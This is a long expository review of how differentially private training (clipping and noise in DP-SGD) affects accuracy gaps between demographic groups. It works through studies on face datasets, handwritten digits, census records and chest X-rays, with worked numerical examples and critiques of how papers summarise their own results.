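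The largest number in the study deserves the least weight. One possible explanation is that the test set contained very few men. Farrand and colleagues don't describe the test set, but if it had the same mix as the training set, 5,000 pictures would include only five men, and each would change the group's score by 20 points. Another is that smiles were balanced across the whole dataset but not among the men.

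### Why strict privacy can narrow the gap

The private model with the strictest privacy level often had a smaller gap than the other private models. In a further test with 30% men, Farrand and colleagues tried clipping bounds of 1, 5 and 10, and the smallest difference between men and women, 4.24 points, came at the strictest privacy level. In the main experiment, the strictest model's gap was also the closest to the non-private model's at every imbalance except the most extreme.

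Farrand and colleagues suggest that clipping and heavy noise obscure the gradients so much that every picture has about the same effect on training. Overall accuracy falls and the gap between the two groups narrows, but accuracy for men does not improve.

Without privacy, the accuracy gap between women and men stayed about constant throughout training. In the private runs it kept growing, and it grew more at ε = 4.98 and 16.2 than at 1.15. Farrand and colleagues attribute the growing gap to clipping, which they think limits learning on the scarce group more and more as the model gets better at classifying the common one.

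If the gap grows as the model learns, its size depends on when training stops. A private run stopped early might have a small gap and low accuracy, and training it longer might widen the gap while improving accuracy for both groups.

Farrand and colleagues also measured demographic parity and equal opportunity, both of which got worse in the very imbalanced datasets at all privacy levels. They consider demographic parity suitable here because smiling and gender are unrelated. That may be roughly true in real life, but it is doubtful in CelebA, where other researchers use this pair of labels to study models that rely on shortcuts.

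### A summary that is stronger than the results

*Neither Private Nor Fair* states in its abstract that "even small imbalances and loose privacy guarantees can cause disparate impacts". Its introduction makes the stronger claim of a "huge impact" on minority groups in datasets with negligible imbalance.

In the results section, however, Farrand and colleagues say of their main chart that imbalance appears to have little effect on the gap until the split reaches 99.9% to 0.1%. The huge impact is presumably the 19- and 52-point gaps, which come from a dataset whose imbalance is not negligible, with 30 men among 30,000 people.

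Under mild imbalance, when men are 30% of the data, a gap of about five points remains. Scarcity is a doubtful explanation for it, because the gap barely changed when the number of men fell from 9,000 to 300, or 1% of the data.

The other possible explanation is that men's smiles are harder to recognize, or that CelebA's labels for them are worse. Women were the majority in every version of the training set, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being scarce from the effect of being male. Two more runs, one with equal numbers of men and women and one with a majority of men, would have settled it. If the model still did worse on men when most of its training pictures showed men, scarcity couldn't be the reason.

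A group that made up 1% of the training data did about as well under private training as one that made up 30%. The summary leaves this result out, though I think it is the more interesting one. It is good news for small groups, at least for tasks like this one.

The digit experiment probably came out so differently because its scarce group was an entire class. The other nine digits don't teach a model what an 8 looks like, so a model trained on few 8s has little to learn from. When men are scarce in smile detection, the model can still learn most of what it needs to know about their smiles from women. Gender classification with few darker-skinned faces likely falls somewhere in between.

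### FairFace has hardly been used

FairFace seems the obvious dataset for these experiments because it has seven race groups of similar size, all drawn mainly from one source. An experimenter could remove pictures from any group and keep the others fixed. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, which surveyed more than 500 papers, lists only one fairness study that uses FairFace, compared with 16 papers that use CelebA.

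That study, *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* by Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021), tests private synthetic data. A developer trains an image generator with differential privacy, uses it to produce artificial pictures, and trains an ordinary classifier on those. The classifier gets the same guarantee as the generator because further computation on a private output can't weaken the guarantee. According to the survey, the study used an automatic skin-tone label with two values, so its comparison left out the race labels that are FairFace's main attraction.

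A later paper, *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data* (2021), reports that Cheng and colleagues found increased disparities between subgroups. It attributes such results on images largely to class imbalance, since the disadvantaged classes are also the rare ones.

The survey covers papers up to June 2021 from seven conferences and some workshops, and only those with words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in their titles, so later or differently titled studies could exist. Still, there is little evidence on private training with FairFace, and one study of synthetic pictures is weak evidence of what DP-SGD would do to a classifier trained directly on the faces.

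Synthetic data also makes scarcity harder to control. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three private generators at several levels of imbalance and privacy. Depending on the generator, a small group could be larger or smaller in the synthetic data than in the original, and classifiers trained on the synthetic data did worse on small groups in either case. An experimenter who sets a group's share at 1% therefore can't assume that it will still be 1% in the classifier's training data.

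In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) still describe the unequal quality of synthetic data across groups as under-explored. Their experiments use tables of artificial and census-type data, not faces.

### What deliberate scarcity can show

Removing images of one group lets an experimenter change that group's size and leave everything else alone. If accuracy for the group drops as it shrinks, and drops faster with private training than without, then group size matters. An audit of a dataset as collected cannot show this as directly, because real groups differ in many ways at once.

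To identify what causes a gap, the experimenter has to change only one thing at a time. Andrey and colleagues do this with artificial data. They start with two groups of equal size, then shrink one to 10% in one setting and make one group's data more complicated in another. Any new gap comes from size in the first setting and from complexity in the second.

Neither the face experiments nor the digit experiment has such a baseline. A reviewer of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper asked for this control, a balanced run to show that private training affects the groups equally when their sizes are equal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked the 8 as their scarce digit because the ordinary model missed it more often than any other, so the scarce group was also the hardest one. In their experiment on photographs of plants and animals, reptiles were fairly rare but both the ordinary and the private model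 did well on them, so size can't be the only thing that matters.

The face experiments also can't separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of its count. Farrand and colleagues always used 30,000 pictures, so 300 men were always 1%, whereas 1% of three million pictures would be 30,000 men. A company with millions of photographs therefore can't tell from these experiments whether its small groups are safe because they contain thousands of people or in danger because they are still only 1% of each batch. Answering that takes an experiment that varies the total number of pictures as well as each group's share.

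Even a perfect scarcity experiment wouldn't measure the gap in a real dataset. About 42% of CelebA's pictures show men, but Farrand and colleagues never tested a share above 30%, so their results don't cover CelebA in its original proportions. Rare groups in a real dataset may also have blurrier pictures, worse labels or a different rate of the target label, and deleting pictures at random to make a group scarce doesn't reproduce these differences.

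However, extreme scarcity also occurs in datasets that weren't altered to create it. Thirty men in 30,000 pictures is one in 1,000, while the smallest combination of race, gender and age in FairFace's training set is about one in 4,000.

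## Why clipping and noise can cost one group more than another

DP-SGD clips every example's gradient to the same bound C and adds noise to the sum, regardless of group. It can still slow learning much more for one group than another, because groups differ in the size of their gradients and in how many examples they contribute to a batch.

### One batch in numbers

Suppose a batch has 256 images, 248 from a majority group and 8 from a minority group. The model does well on the majority images, so each of their gradients has length 0.5. It makes large mistakes on the minority images, so each of their gradients has length 5. For simplicity, assume all gradients within a group point in the same direction. The clipping bound is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction.

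| | Majority | Minority | Minority's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 248 | 8 | 3% |
| Summed length before clipping | 124 | 40 | 24% |
| Summed length after clipping | 124 | 8 | 6% |
| Noise, relative to the clipped sum | 0.6% | 10% | |

Before clipping, the eight minority pictures supply almost a quarter of the summed gradient, because the examples a model gets badly wrong produce the largest gradients. Clipping removes four-fifths of the minority's contribution and none of the majority's. Noise equal to 2% of the minority's sum before clipping is therefore about 10% of it afterward.

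In practice, gradients within a group point in different directions and partly cancel, but the noise stays the same size. If the eight clipped gradients pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of about 2.8, and the noise would be 28% of that.

Noise of 10% in a single step does little harm because it mostly averages out over many steps. Slower learning on the minority matters more. While the model makes large mistakes on minority examples, their gradients stay large and clipping keeps shrinking them. Ordinary training could continue until the minority catches up, but every extra step of private training increases ε.

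### The digit experiment, one ingredient at a time

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise separately in their experiment on handwritten digits, in which only 500 training pictures showed an 8:

| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Clipping and noise each lower accuracy by four points when used alone. Together they lower it by 20 points, from 97% to 77%, which is more than the 8 points their separate effects add up to.

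Their explanation is that the network can still learn the 8s with either clipping or noise alone. With noise only, the 8s' gradients are long enough to stand out from the noise. With clipping only, the shortened gradients can still change the parts of the network that other digits don't affect. With both, the noise is about as large as the clipped gradients and obscures them. An average batch held only two or three 8s, so the sum of their clipped gradients had a length of about 2.3 at most. The noise along any direction was a third of that.

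The gradient lengths fit this explanation. In ordinary training, the average gradient started at 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the common digits, and both fell below 1 within ten passes over the data. In private training, the average for the 8s rose to 170 and was still 110 after sixty passes, while the average for the common digits fell from 23 to 11. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Clipping to length 1 removes over 99% of a gradient of length 110.

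Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, with the same network size, noise level, batch size and clipping bound. Their private model's accuracy on the 8s fell from 93% to 25%, a loss of 68 points, compared with 20 in the original experiment. The main difference in the reported settings is the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters. Xu, Du and Wu used 0.01, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 0.05. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on tuning.

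They also ran the control that a reviewer of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper had asked for. With all 5,851 of the 8s in the training set, private training lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on the 8s and 8.5 points on the 2s. For digits, at least, making the 8s scarce caused the unequal losses in accuracy.

### Gradient length or group size?

Xu and colleagues then trained a simple model, logistic regression, to predict income from two sets of census records, Adult and Dutch. The table shows each group's average gradient at the end of private training and how much accuracy it lost compared with ordinary training. For the Dutch rows, they used a version of the data with 30,000 men but only 10,000 women.

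| Data | Group | Records | Average gradient | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2s | 5,958 | 13.5 | 7.1 points |
| Digits | 8s | 500 | 100.5 | 68.1 points |
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 0.41 | 7.4 points |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 0.12 | 2.8 points |
| Dutch | Men | 30,000 | 0.11 | 8.6 points |
| Dutch | Women | 10,000 | 0.52 | 24.0 points |

In every pair, the group with the longer gradients lost more. In Adult, that group was men, who make up two-thirds of the records. Xu and colleagues conclude that long gradients directly cause unequal losses, and that a group's small size is only one possible cause of long gradients.

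Group size matters more in the results than the discussion suggests. The original Dutch data have almost equal numbers of men and women. On those data, men lost 15.3 points under private training and women lost 4.7. With two-thirds of the women removed, men lost 8.6 points and women lost 24.0.

It is also hard to tell whether long gradients cause a group's poor performance or result from it. Xu and colleagues measured them in the private model, where a group that the model has learned badly will have long gradients for that reason alone. In the ordinary Adult model, women had slightly longer average gradients than men (0.11 against 0.08), but men lost more under private training, so the ordinary model's final gradients would have pointed to the wrong group.

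They also derive a formula for how far one private step strays from a group's true average gradient. If the group has b examples in the batch with gradients g₁ to g_b, the expected error is at most

(1/b) · C/ε + (1/b) · Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)

where ε is the privacy parameter of that single step. The first term comes from the noise and shrinks as the group contributes more examples. The second is the average length that clipping removes, and it doesn't depend on the group's size. In the batch of 256, clipping removes 4 from each minority gradient and nothing from the majority's, while the noise adds an error of 0.1 for the minority and 0.003 for the majority.

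By this measure, clipping harms the minority forty times as much as noise does. But in the digit experiment, clipping alone lowered accuracy by only four points. The error in one step is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy, because a group can still catch up when clipping shortens its gradients at every step, as long as the noise doesn't hide them.

Gradient length may also explain why training on few pictures of men had so little effect on Farrand and colleagues' smile detector. If the model learns about men's smiles from pictures of women, the gradients for men shrink even when there are few men in the data. Farrand and colleagues didn't report gradient lengths for the two groups, so this is only a guess.

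### A step in the wrong direction

Esipova and colleagues, who ran the CelebA experiment on eyeglass wearers, argue that the main problem is unequal clipping, because it changes the direction of the step, an effect they call gradient misalignment. If clipping shortened every gradient by the same factor, each step would be shorter but would point the same way, and a higher learning rate would make up for it.

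Suppose that in the batch of 256 the two groups' gradients are at right angles, so a step that helps one group neither helps nor harms the other. Before clipping, the summed gradient points 18 degrees away from the majority's direction, towards the minority's. Clipping reduces this angle to 4 degrees.

Now suppose that the two groups' gradients conflict slightly, with an angle of about 102 degrees between them. The majority's gradients, which sum to 124, then push the model 24.8 units in the direction that is worse for the minority. Before clipping, the minority's gradients push 40 units the other way, so the step still helps the minority by 15.2. After clipping, they push only 8 units, so the step harms the minority by 16.8, even before private training adds any noise.

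This is consistent with Xu and colleagues, who also note that clipping turns the step towards the group with shorter gradients. But it means gradient length alone can't predict the harm, which also depends on how much the two groups' gradients conflict.

### Inputs and the decision boundary

Tran and colleagues (2021) attribute the unequal harm to the length (norm) of a group's input vectors and to how close its examples are to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

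Logistic regression shows how the size of a group's mistakes and the length of its inputs could both matter. The model computes a probability p that the answer is "yes" from an input vector x. Let y be 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The gradient for one example is then (p − y) · x, and its length is the size of the mistake, |p − y|, times the length of x. If one group's inputs are twice as long as another's, its gradients are twice as long for the same mistakes, so clipping affects it more.

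Adding noise with variance s² to each parameter raises an example's expected loss, the error score that training tries to minimize, by approximately

½ · s² · p(1 − p) · ‖x‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an example on the boundary, where p = 0.5, and 0.0475 for one where p = 0.95. The same noise therefore raises the loss about five times as much for the example on the boundary. Noise would raise the loss more for a group with many borderline faces or X-rays, even if the group were large and its gradients were small.

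Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, agree that distance from the boundary matters. But they object that this analysis uses an approximation that is loose for common loss functions, and that a change in loss may not change any decision. For example, if a sick patient's predicted probability of disease falls from 99% to 80%, the loss rises but the diagnosis stays the same.

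### Strong and weak features

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* studies how a small network learns during private training. In its simplified data, each picture has two patches, one with a feature that reveals the correct class and one with random background. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and pictures with the rare feature form the minority group.

The paper proves an upper limit on the test loss of each group. The part of that limit that comes from the privacy noise is inversely proportional to the product of three numbers:

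- the group's share of the training data
- the strength of its feature divided by the size of the privacy noise
- a clipping factor, which is smaller for groups with longer gradients

Halving a group's share of the examples therefore doubles this part of the limit on its noise-related loss. In the paper's artificial dataset, the most favored group has 44% of the examples and a feature of strength 4, and the least favored has 11% and a feature of strength 0.5. These values make the limit about 13 times as high for the least favored group as for the most favored. In the experiment, the gaps between the groups' losses widened as the noise increased.

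The evidence from real pictures is weaker. In the handwritten digit experiments, most errors were on badly written digits. Shrinking the digit until padding made up 75% of the picture lowered the private model's accuracy from 97% to 86%, but small digits are probably harder for ordinary models too, and the results don't include an ordinary model for comparison. The main experiments use digits and everyday objects, not faces.

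This analysis partly conflicts with Tran and colleagues' on the effect of long inputs. In the logistic regression formula, noise harms a group with longer inputs more if the model's predictions are equally confident for both groups. In the two-layer network, the limit on noise-related loss is lower for a group with a stronger feature, even though clipping shortens that group's gradients more. The results differ because the formula adds noise to a finished model, whereas the two-layer analysis covers the whole of training, during which a strong feature is easier to learn despite the noise. Experiments would be needed to show which effect is larger for photographs of faces.

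### When every subgroup is tiny

Clipping and noise are steps in particular training methods, so a better method might avoid the harm they do. Sanyal, Hu and Yang prove a limit that applies to every differentially private method in *How unfair is private learning?* (2022). They consider data with a few large subgroups and a huge number of tiny ones (a "long tail"). For example, CelebA's forty labels could define over a trillion subgroups, and many of the subgroups that occur contain a single picture.

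Their argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose that a subgroup has ℓ training examples, that its correct answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and that no other data give any hint. Changing the answer means changing ℓ records. Sanyal and colleagues count one changed record as one difference between datasets, so if δ is 0, the change can alter the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most e^(ℓε). A model that almost always predicts "yes" when "yes" is correct must therefore still predict it fairly often when "no" is correct. Averaged over the two cases, its error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^(ℓε)):

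| Training examples in the subgroup | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 11.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With strict privacy, a model can do little better than guess on a subgroup with one example. If many such subgroups together make up a small part of the data, their error rate can be high while the overall error rate stays low. Sanyal and colleagues prove that for any ε up to 1.11, there are datasets on which a private method has an overall error below 2.5% but an error at least 50 percentage points higher on the tiny subgroups, if it makes no mistakes on subgroups it has seen more than once.

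At an extremely small ε, the model also fails on the large subgroups, so the gap narrows, as it did in Farrand and colleagues' strictest runs.

The table also shows that the result matters little at ε = 8, which many image experiments use, because a single example is enough to bring the unavoidable error down to one in 3,000. Private models at that level may still do badly on small groups, but the unavoidable error is too small to explain it.

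### The tiny subgroups of CelebA

Sanyal and colleagues tested their theory on CelebA by training a ResNet-50 network to predict "Male". They used eleven of the other labels, including "Wearing Hat" and "Pointy Nose", to divide the pictures into up to 2,048 subgroups. They then pooled the subgroups with fewer than 40 test pictures into one minority group and compared its accuracy with that of the whole test set. The gap grew as privacy became stricter and was largest when they pooled only the smallest subgroups. They report these results in charts without exact figures.

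The theorem probably doesn't explain these results, although they agree with its direction. Clipping and noise are a more likely cause. The training set is about eight times as large as the test set, so a subgroup with 39 test pictures would have around 300 training pictures. The unavoidable error for a subgroup of that size is practically zero at ε = 1. CelebA also breaks the theorem's assumption that other data give no hint about the subgroup, because a model can learn to tell men from women in hats from pictures of people without hats.

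When they chose a different set of eleven labels that produced subgroups of similar sizes, private training did not widen the gap in the same way. They conclude that small size alone doesn't determine which subgroups lose accuracy.

They don't say what made the difference, but it may be the choice of labels. The first set includes "Wearing Lipstick" and "Heavy Makeup", which are strong clues to how CelebA's labellers judged gender, and "Blurry", "Eyeglasses" and "Wearing Hat", which describe faces that are harder to see. Rare combinations in this set could include many people whose gender is hard to classify, such as men in makeup. The second set has fewer labels of this kind, though it includes "Wearing Necktie". Label errors could also matter. People who relabelled CelebA agreed on "Pointy Nose" only about half the time, so pictures end up in rare combinations partly by chance.

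### When groups are large and few

Mangold and colleagues prove that the change in the gap can't exceed a limit that shrinks as the dataset grows.

The first result limits how much the accuracy of two similar models can differ within each group. The confidence margin of an example is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other. If moving from the ordinary model to the private one shifts every margin by at most 0.1, only examples whose original margin was between −0.1 and 0.1 can change between right and wrong. Suppose that 2% of group A and 8% of group B have original margins in that range. Group A's accuracy can then change by at most 2 points and group B's by at most 8, so the gap between them can change by at most 10. If almost no one in either group has a margin that small, the gap can hardly change.

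They then limit how far the private model can be from the ordinary one. Combining the two parts gives a limit on the change in the gap that is proportional to

√p / (n · ε)

where p is the number of model parameters and n is the number of training examples. Doubling the dataset halves the limit, if the margins stay the same.

Their CelebA test used the dataset's labels, not its pictures. They trained a logistic regression model to predict one label from the others, leaving out sex, and then added noise to the finished model's parameters, a method called output perturbation. With 182,339 training records and ε = 1, they calculated that, with 99% probability, the difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy would change by at most 9.75 points, averaged over men and women. The gap between men and women could therefore change by up to 19.5 points. On a census dataset with 1.5 million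 records and fewer inputs, the corresponding limit was 0.26 points.

In tests of 100 private models for each setting, fairness changed by less than the limit. The limit applies in both directions, so private training can't make a model much fairer either. It also doesn't guarantee that the private model is fair, because the ordinary model may have a large gap to begin with.

These calculations don't apply to the face experiments. The proof that the private model stays close to the ordinary one requires a training problem with a single best solution, which deep networks don't have. The ResNet-18 in the face experiments also has far more parameters, about 11 million, so the √p in the formula is about 3,300, compared with about 6 for the CelebA model. If nothing else changed, the limit would be some 500 times higher, which is far above 100 percentage points and therefore uninformative.

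### Why both theorems can be true

Sanyal and colleagues show that private training can leave a large gap however much data there is, while Mangold and colleagues show that its effect on the gap disappears with more data. Both results can hold because the datasets grow in different ways.

In Mangold and colleagues' result, the margins and the number of parameters stay the same as the dataset grows, as they might with two large groups such as men and women. Ten times as many records would then include ten times as many women, and each parameter would need only a tenth of the noise. Sanyal and colleagues instead let the number of tiny subgroups grow with the dataset, so ten times as many records bring ten times as many subgroups, each still with only one or two examples.

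When a model has a separate parameter for every subgroup, the kind of training that Mangold and colleagues study lets one example among n move its subgroup's parameter away from zero by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the subgroup's margin shrinks as fast as the noise does. With a million records instead of a thousand, the noise and the margin are both a thousand times smaller, and the model is about as likely to get the subgroup wrong as before. Mangold and colleagues' limit reflects this, because it becomes very high when margins are tiny.

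Mangold and colleagues consider such impossibility results unrealistic. That seems fair for audits by sex or broad age band, where each group has thousands of examples, but less convincing for groups defined by several attributes, such as FairFace's few Middle Eastern women over 70. Collecting more photographs in the same way would enlarge these small groups very slowly.

### Long gradients also weaken privacy protection

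The ε of a DP-SGD run is a worst-case figure, calculated as if every example's gradient reached the clipping bound at every step. An example with shorter gradients changes the sum less, so the noise hides it better. In the batch of 256, a majority example shifts the sum by 0.5 and a minority example by 1. If this held at every step, the majority example's own ε would be roughly half as large.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate an ε for each training example from its actual gradients during a particular run. To test this on UTKFace, they used about 15,000 pictures of people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and removed a few so that each group had equal numbers of men and women. They trained a network to predict gender.

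Individual values of ε ranged from 0.1 to 4.5, with higher values meaning weaker privacy protection. The model was least accurate for Asian people, who also had the weakest protection on average. Their average ε was 35.1% higher than that of Indian people, for whom the model was most accurate. The same pattern held when the network predicted whether a person was under 30. In tests on pictures of everyday objects, the average ε for cats, the least accurate class, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the most accurate.

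This is likely because examples with a high loss tend to have large gradients. Across four tasks, including both UTKFace tasks, the correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final loss was above 0.9.

Group size doesn't explain the ranking. The Indian group had the best accuracy and privacy results, although it was the second smallest, with about 2,800 pictures. The Asian group was the smallest, with about 2,000, and the White group was more than twice as large as the Indian group. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that gradient length matters more than size, but the evidence comes from one dataset whose race labels are probably one person's opinion.

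The stated guarantee covers every example, so everyone in the experiment had at least that much protection, but some had more than others. Yu and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks and report that the differences in ε match differences in actual risk. A developer can't simply publish each person's ε, because it depends on the private data, but can safely tell each person their own.

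A common way to reduce accuracy gaps is to give more weight to the examples that a model gets wrong, but Yu and colleagues point out that this would make the difference in privacy larger.

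## Private training on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray experiments test private training on the patient groups found in hospital records, without artificially shrinking any group. In the best-known one, Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained private classifiers on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston.

### A network that first learned from photographs

Berrada and colleagues first trained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public photographs of ordinary things, without differential privacy. They then fine-tuned every layer on CheXpert's X-rays with DP-SGD.

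For CheXpert, they averaged the AUC over the same five findings as Irvin and colleagues, and for MIMIC-CXR over all 14 labels. The table gives it as a percentage:

| | Without privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

On CheXpert, private training at ε = 8 lowered the score by only 0.7 points, though this estimate is imprecise because the official test set covers just 500 patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the loss was 1.6 points, measured on about 32,000 test images. The best published CheXpert result, from an ensemble of non-private models, was 93.0%.

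Berrada and colleagues credit four choices, in order of importance:

1. They used a network without batch normalization, a common component that mixes information between the images in a batch. DP-SGD can't work with it because it needs a separate gradient for each image.
2. They used batches of 4,096 X-rays, against 1,024 for the ordinary model.
3. They tuned the noise level carefully.
4. They averaged the model's parameters over many training steps, which smooths out some of the noise.

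Large batches help because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size. At ε = 8, the noise in one step was about 1.9 times as long as the largest possible sum of clipped gradients. It was 13 times as long in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's gender test, and 73 times in Farrand and colleagues' smile detector at ε = 4.98. This difference in relative noise probably explains much of the difference in accuracy between the face experiments and the chest X-ray experiment.

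Private training also takes a lot of computing. The private run at ε = 8 took 42 hours on specialized chips, while the ordinary run took about an hour.

### Gaps by age and sex

For the group comparison, Berrada and colleagues retrained the models on their own split of CheXpert's training patients. They compared men and women, five age ranges (18–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and over 80) and combinations of age and sex. They repeated the training 20 times, both with and without privacy.

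The average gaps at ε = 8 were similar to those without privacy. The change in the gap showed no relationship with group size, so small groups did not systematically lose more. The largest gap in each model was higher without privacy than with it. Among the private models, this gap stayed about the same or shrank a little as ε rose from 0.5 to 8. Berrada and colleagues present the gaps in charts without exact figures.

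This is good evidence that private training does not have to widen gaps by age and sex. The dataset is realistic, and with 20 runs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance in a single model.

However, this measure of the gap makes changes look smaller, because it subtracts a group's AUC from the AUC for everyone, including that group. If private training lowered the AUC by two points for women and not at all for men, the overall AUC would fall by roughly 0.8 points, since women supply 41% of CheXpert's images. The women's gap would then grow by only about 1.2 points instead of two.

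### Race and insurance in the Boston data

Berrada and colleagues could study more groups in MIMIC-CXR because they could link its X-rays to hospital admission records. They compared patients by sex, age, race and type of insurance, after removing the few whose recorded race or insurance type differed between admissions.

On average, the change in the gap was close to zero for groups of every size, though it varied more for small groups. But in a chart of each model's largest gap, private models had smaller gaps than ordinary ones by age and insurance, and larger gaps by race and sex.

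According to the abstract, the private medical classifiers "do not exhibit larger performance disparities" than non-private models. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording in the results section, that the gaps are "not systematically worse".

The larger race gap might not mean that private training harms a particular race. With six race categories, the largest gap tends to grow when results for small groups become more erratic, even if no group does worse on average. A hospital should still measure the gaps in the model it plans to use, because its patients get that one model and not the average of 20.

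### When a class is too small to learn

Berrada and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found large gaps because the private models in them were inaccurate overall. To test this, they used a standard set of small images in ten classes, such as cats and cars, and compared private models that were about 81% accurate with ordinary models whose training they had stopped at about 80%. Accuracy on the worst class was about the same for both.

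That changed when they cut the number of cat pictures to 10%, about 500. The private model at ε = 8 then never predicted "cat", though it was still about 75% accurate overall. When they cut the number of car pictures to 10%, the private model did much worse on cars than non-private models with the same overall accuracy.

As with the handwritten 8s, a class with few examples is a harder test of private training than a patient group with few examples. But Berrada and colleagues accept that a group may need some minimum size before private training works as well for it as ordinary training does.

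### Age gaps in a German hospital

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, used 193,311 chest X-rays from the university hospital in Aachen. Radiologists had labelled these images by hand, so the study avoids the errors of a program that reads reports. The researchers pretrained a small network of 4.9 million parameters on MIMIC-CXR and then trained it on the Aachen images at six privacy levels. The table gives the AUC, averaged over eight labels, at three of them:

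| ε | Everyone | Men | Women | Under 30 | 80 and over | Under 30 minus 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 89.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 91.6% | 88.2% | 3.5 points |
| 7.89 | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 85.5% | 4.2 points |
| 1.06 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 4.7 points |
| 0.29 | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 86.5% | 81.3% | 5.2 points |

The gap between men and women stayed small. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients was larger at all six privacy levels than without private training, though it didn't grow steadily as privacy became stricter.

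Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training "largely does not amplify discrimination". They base this mainly on what they call the statistical parity difference, which in their version compares the share of correct predictions in a group with the share among everyone else. By that measure, patients aged 80 and over were 2.7 points behind without privacy, 2.9 points behind at ε = 7.89 and 1.6 points behind at ε = 0.29. Patients under 30 were 4.0 points ahead without privacy and 7.1 points ahead at ε = 0.29.

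The oldest patients' disadvantage grew in AUC but not in accuracy. I would trust the AUC more here, because accuracy also depends on the threshold chosen for each model. The AUC gap grew by less than a point at ε = 7.89 and by less than two points at the strictest privacy level. This growth is uncertain, because the researchers estimated the spread by resampling the test set and don't report repeated training runs for the X-rays.

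Group size can't explain the pattern, because the model lost less performance on patients under 30 than on those aged 80 and over, even though the training set had only 4,279 images of the younger group and 21,137 of the older. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients can hold still and breathe in properly, and have fewer other illnesses. Their explanation fits Xu and colleagues' view that difficult examples lose more than rare ones.

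At ε = 7.89, the AUC fell by 3.8 points for congestion and by 1.6 for fluid around the right lung. Across the eight labels, the size of the drop was unrelated to the number of examples (a correlation of 0.06). Labels on which the non-private model did worse tended to lose more (a correlation of 0.44), but with so few labels, this could easily be chance.

### A much larger loss on CheXpert

Berrada and colleagues' results might suggest that any hospital could start with a network trained on photographs and lose almost nothing by adding privacy. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, got very different results with ordinary settings. They trained a network of 49.5 million parameters on five X-ray collections, including CheXpert, from five starting points:

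- random parameters
- a network trained on labelled photographs
- a network trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled web images
- a network trained on MIMIC-CXR without privacy
- a network trained on MIMIC-CXR with DP-SGD, at ε = 7.93

The table shows the AUC on CheXpert and the gap in AUC between the best and worst of three age bands. The gaps are averages over all five collections because the researchers don't report them separately for CheXpert.

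| Starting point | CheXpert, no privacy | CheXpert, ε ≤ 9 | CheXpert, ε ≤ 1 | Age gap, no privacy | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Photographs | 81.8% | 69.3% | 67.2% | 6.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Web images | 83.0% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| X-rays | 83.5% | 78.4% | 78.0% | 3.9 points | 4.4 points |
| X-rays, private | 82.0% | 72.5% | 72.9% | 6.1 points | 7.2 points |

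In the 2026 study, private training at ε ≤ 9 lowered the AUC by 12.5 points for models pretrained on photographs, compared with 0.7 points at ε = 8 for Berrada and colleagues. The two teams tested partly different findings, but differences in training more likely explain the gap. The 2026 study used batches of 128. With a batch that small and a network that large, any noise level above 0.5 makes the noise vector more than 27 times as long as the largest possible sum of gradients. The study also pretrained on a smaller collection of photographs. The researchers note that very large batches and long training can recover much of the lost AUC, but that hospitals rarely have the resources.

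The age gap grew by 0.5 to 1.2 points for the three best starting points and shrank for the two worst. The smaller gap was not an improvement, because the worst group's AUC fell by 17.7 points when starting from photographs, compared with 5.9 points when starting from X-rays. Patients aged 70 and over were the worst-off group in 20 of the 25 combinations of collection and starting point at ε ≤ 1. The gap between men and women averaged less than two points.

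The researchers trained each model only once, so a half-point change in the age gap is weak evidence by itself. But the age gap also widened a little in the Aachen study.

The best starting point is a network trained without privacy protection on X-rays from thousands of Boston patients, and the privacy guarantee for CheXpert's patients doesn't cover them. Starting from the privately pretrained network protects the Boston patients too, but lowers AUC by about five points on average.

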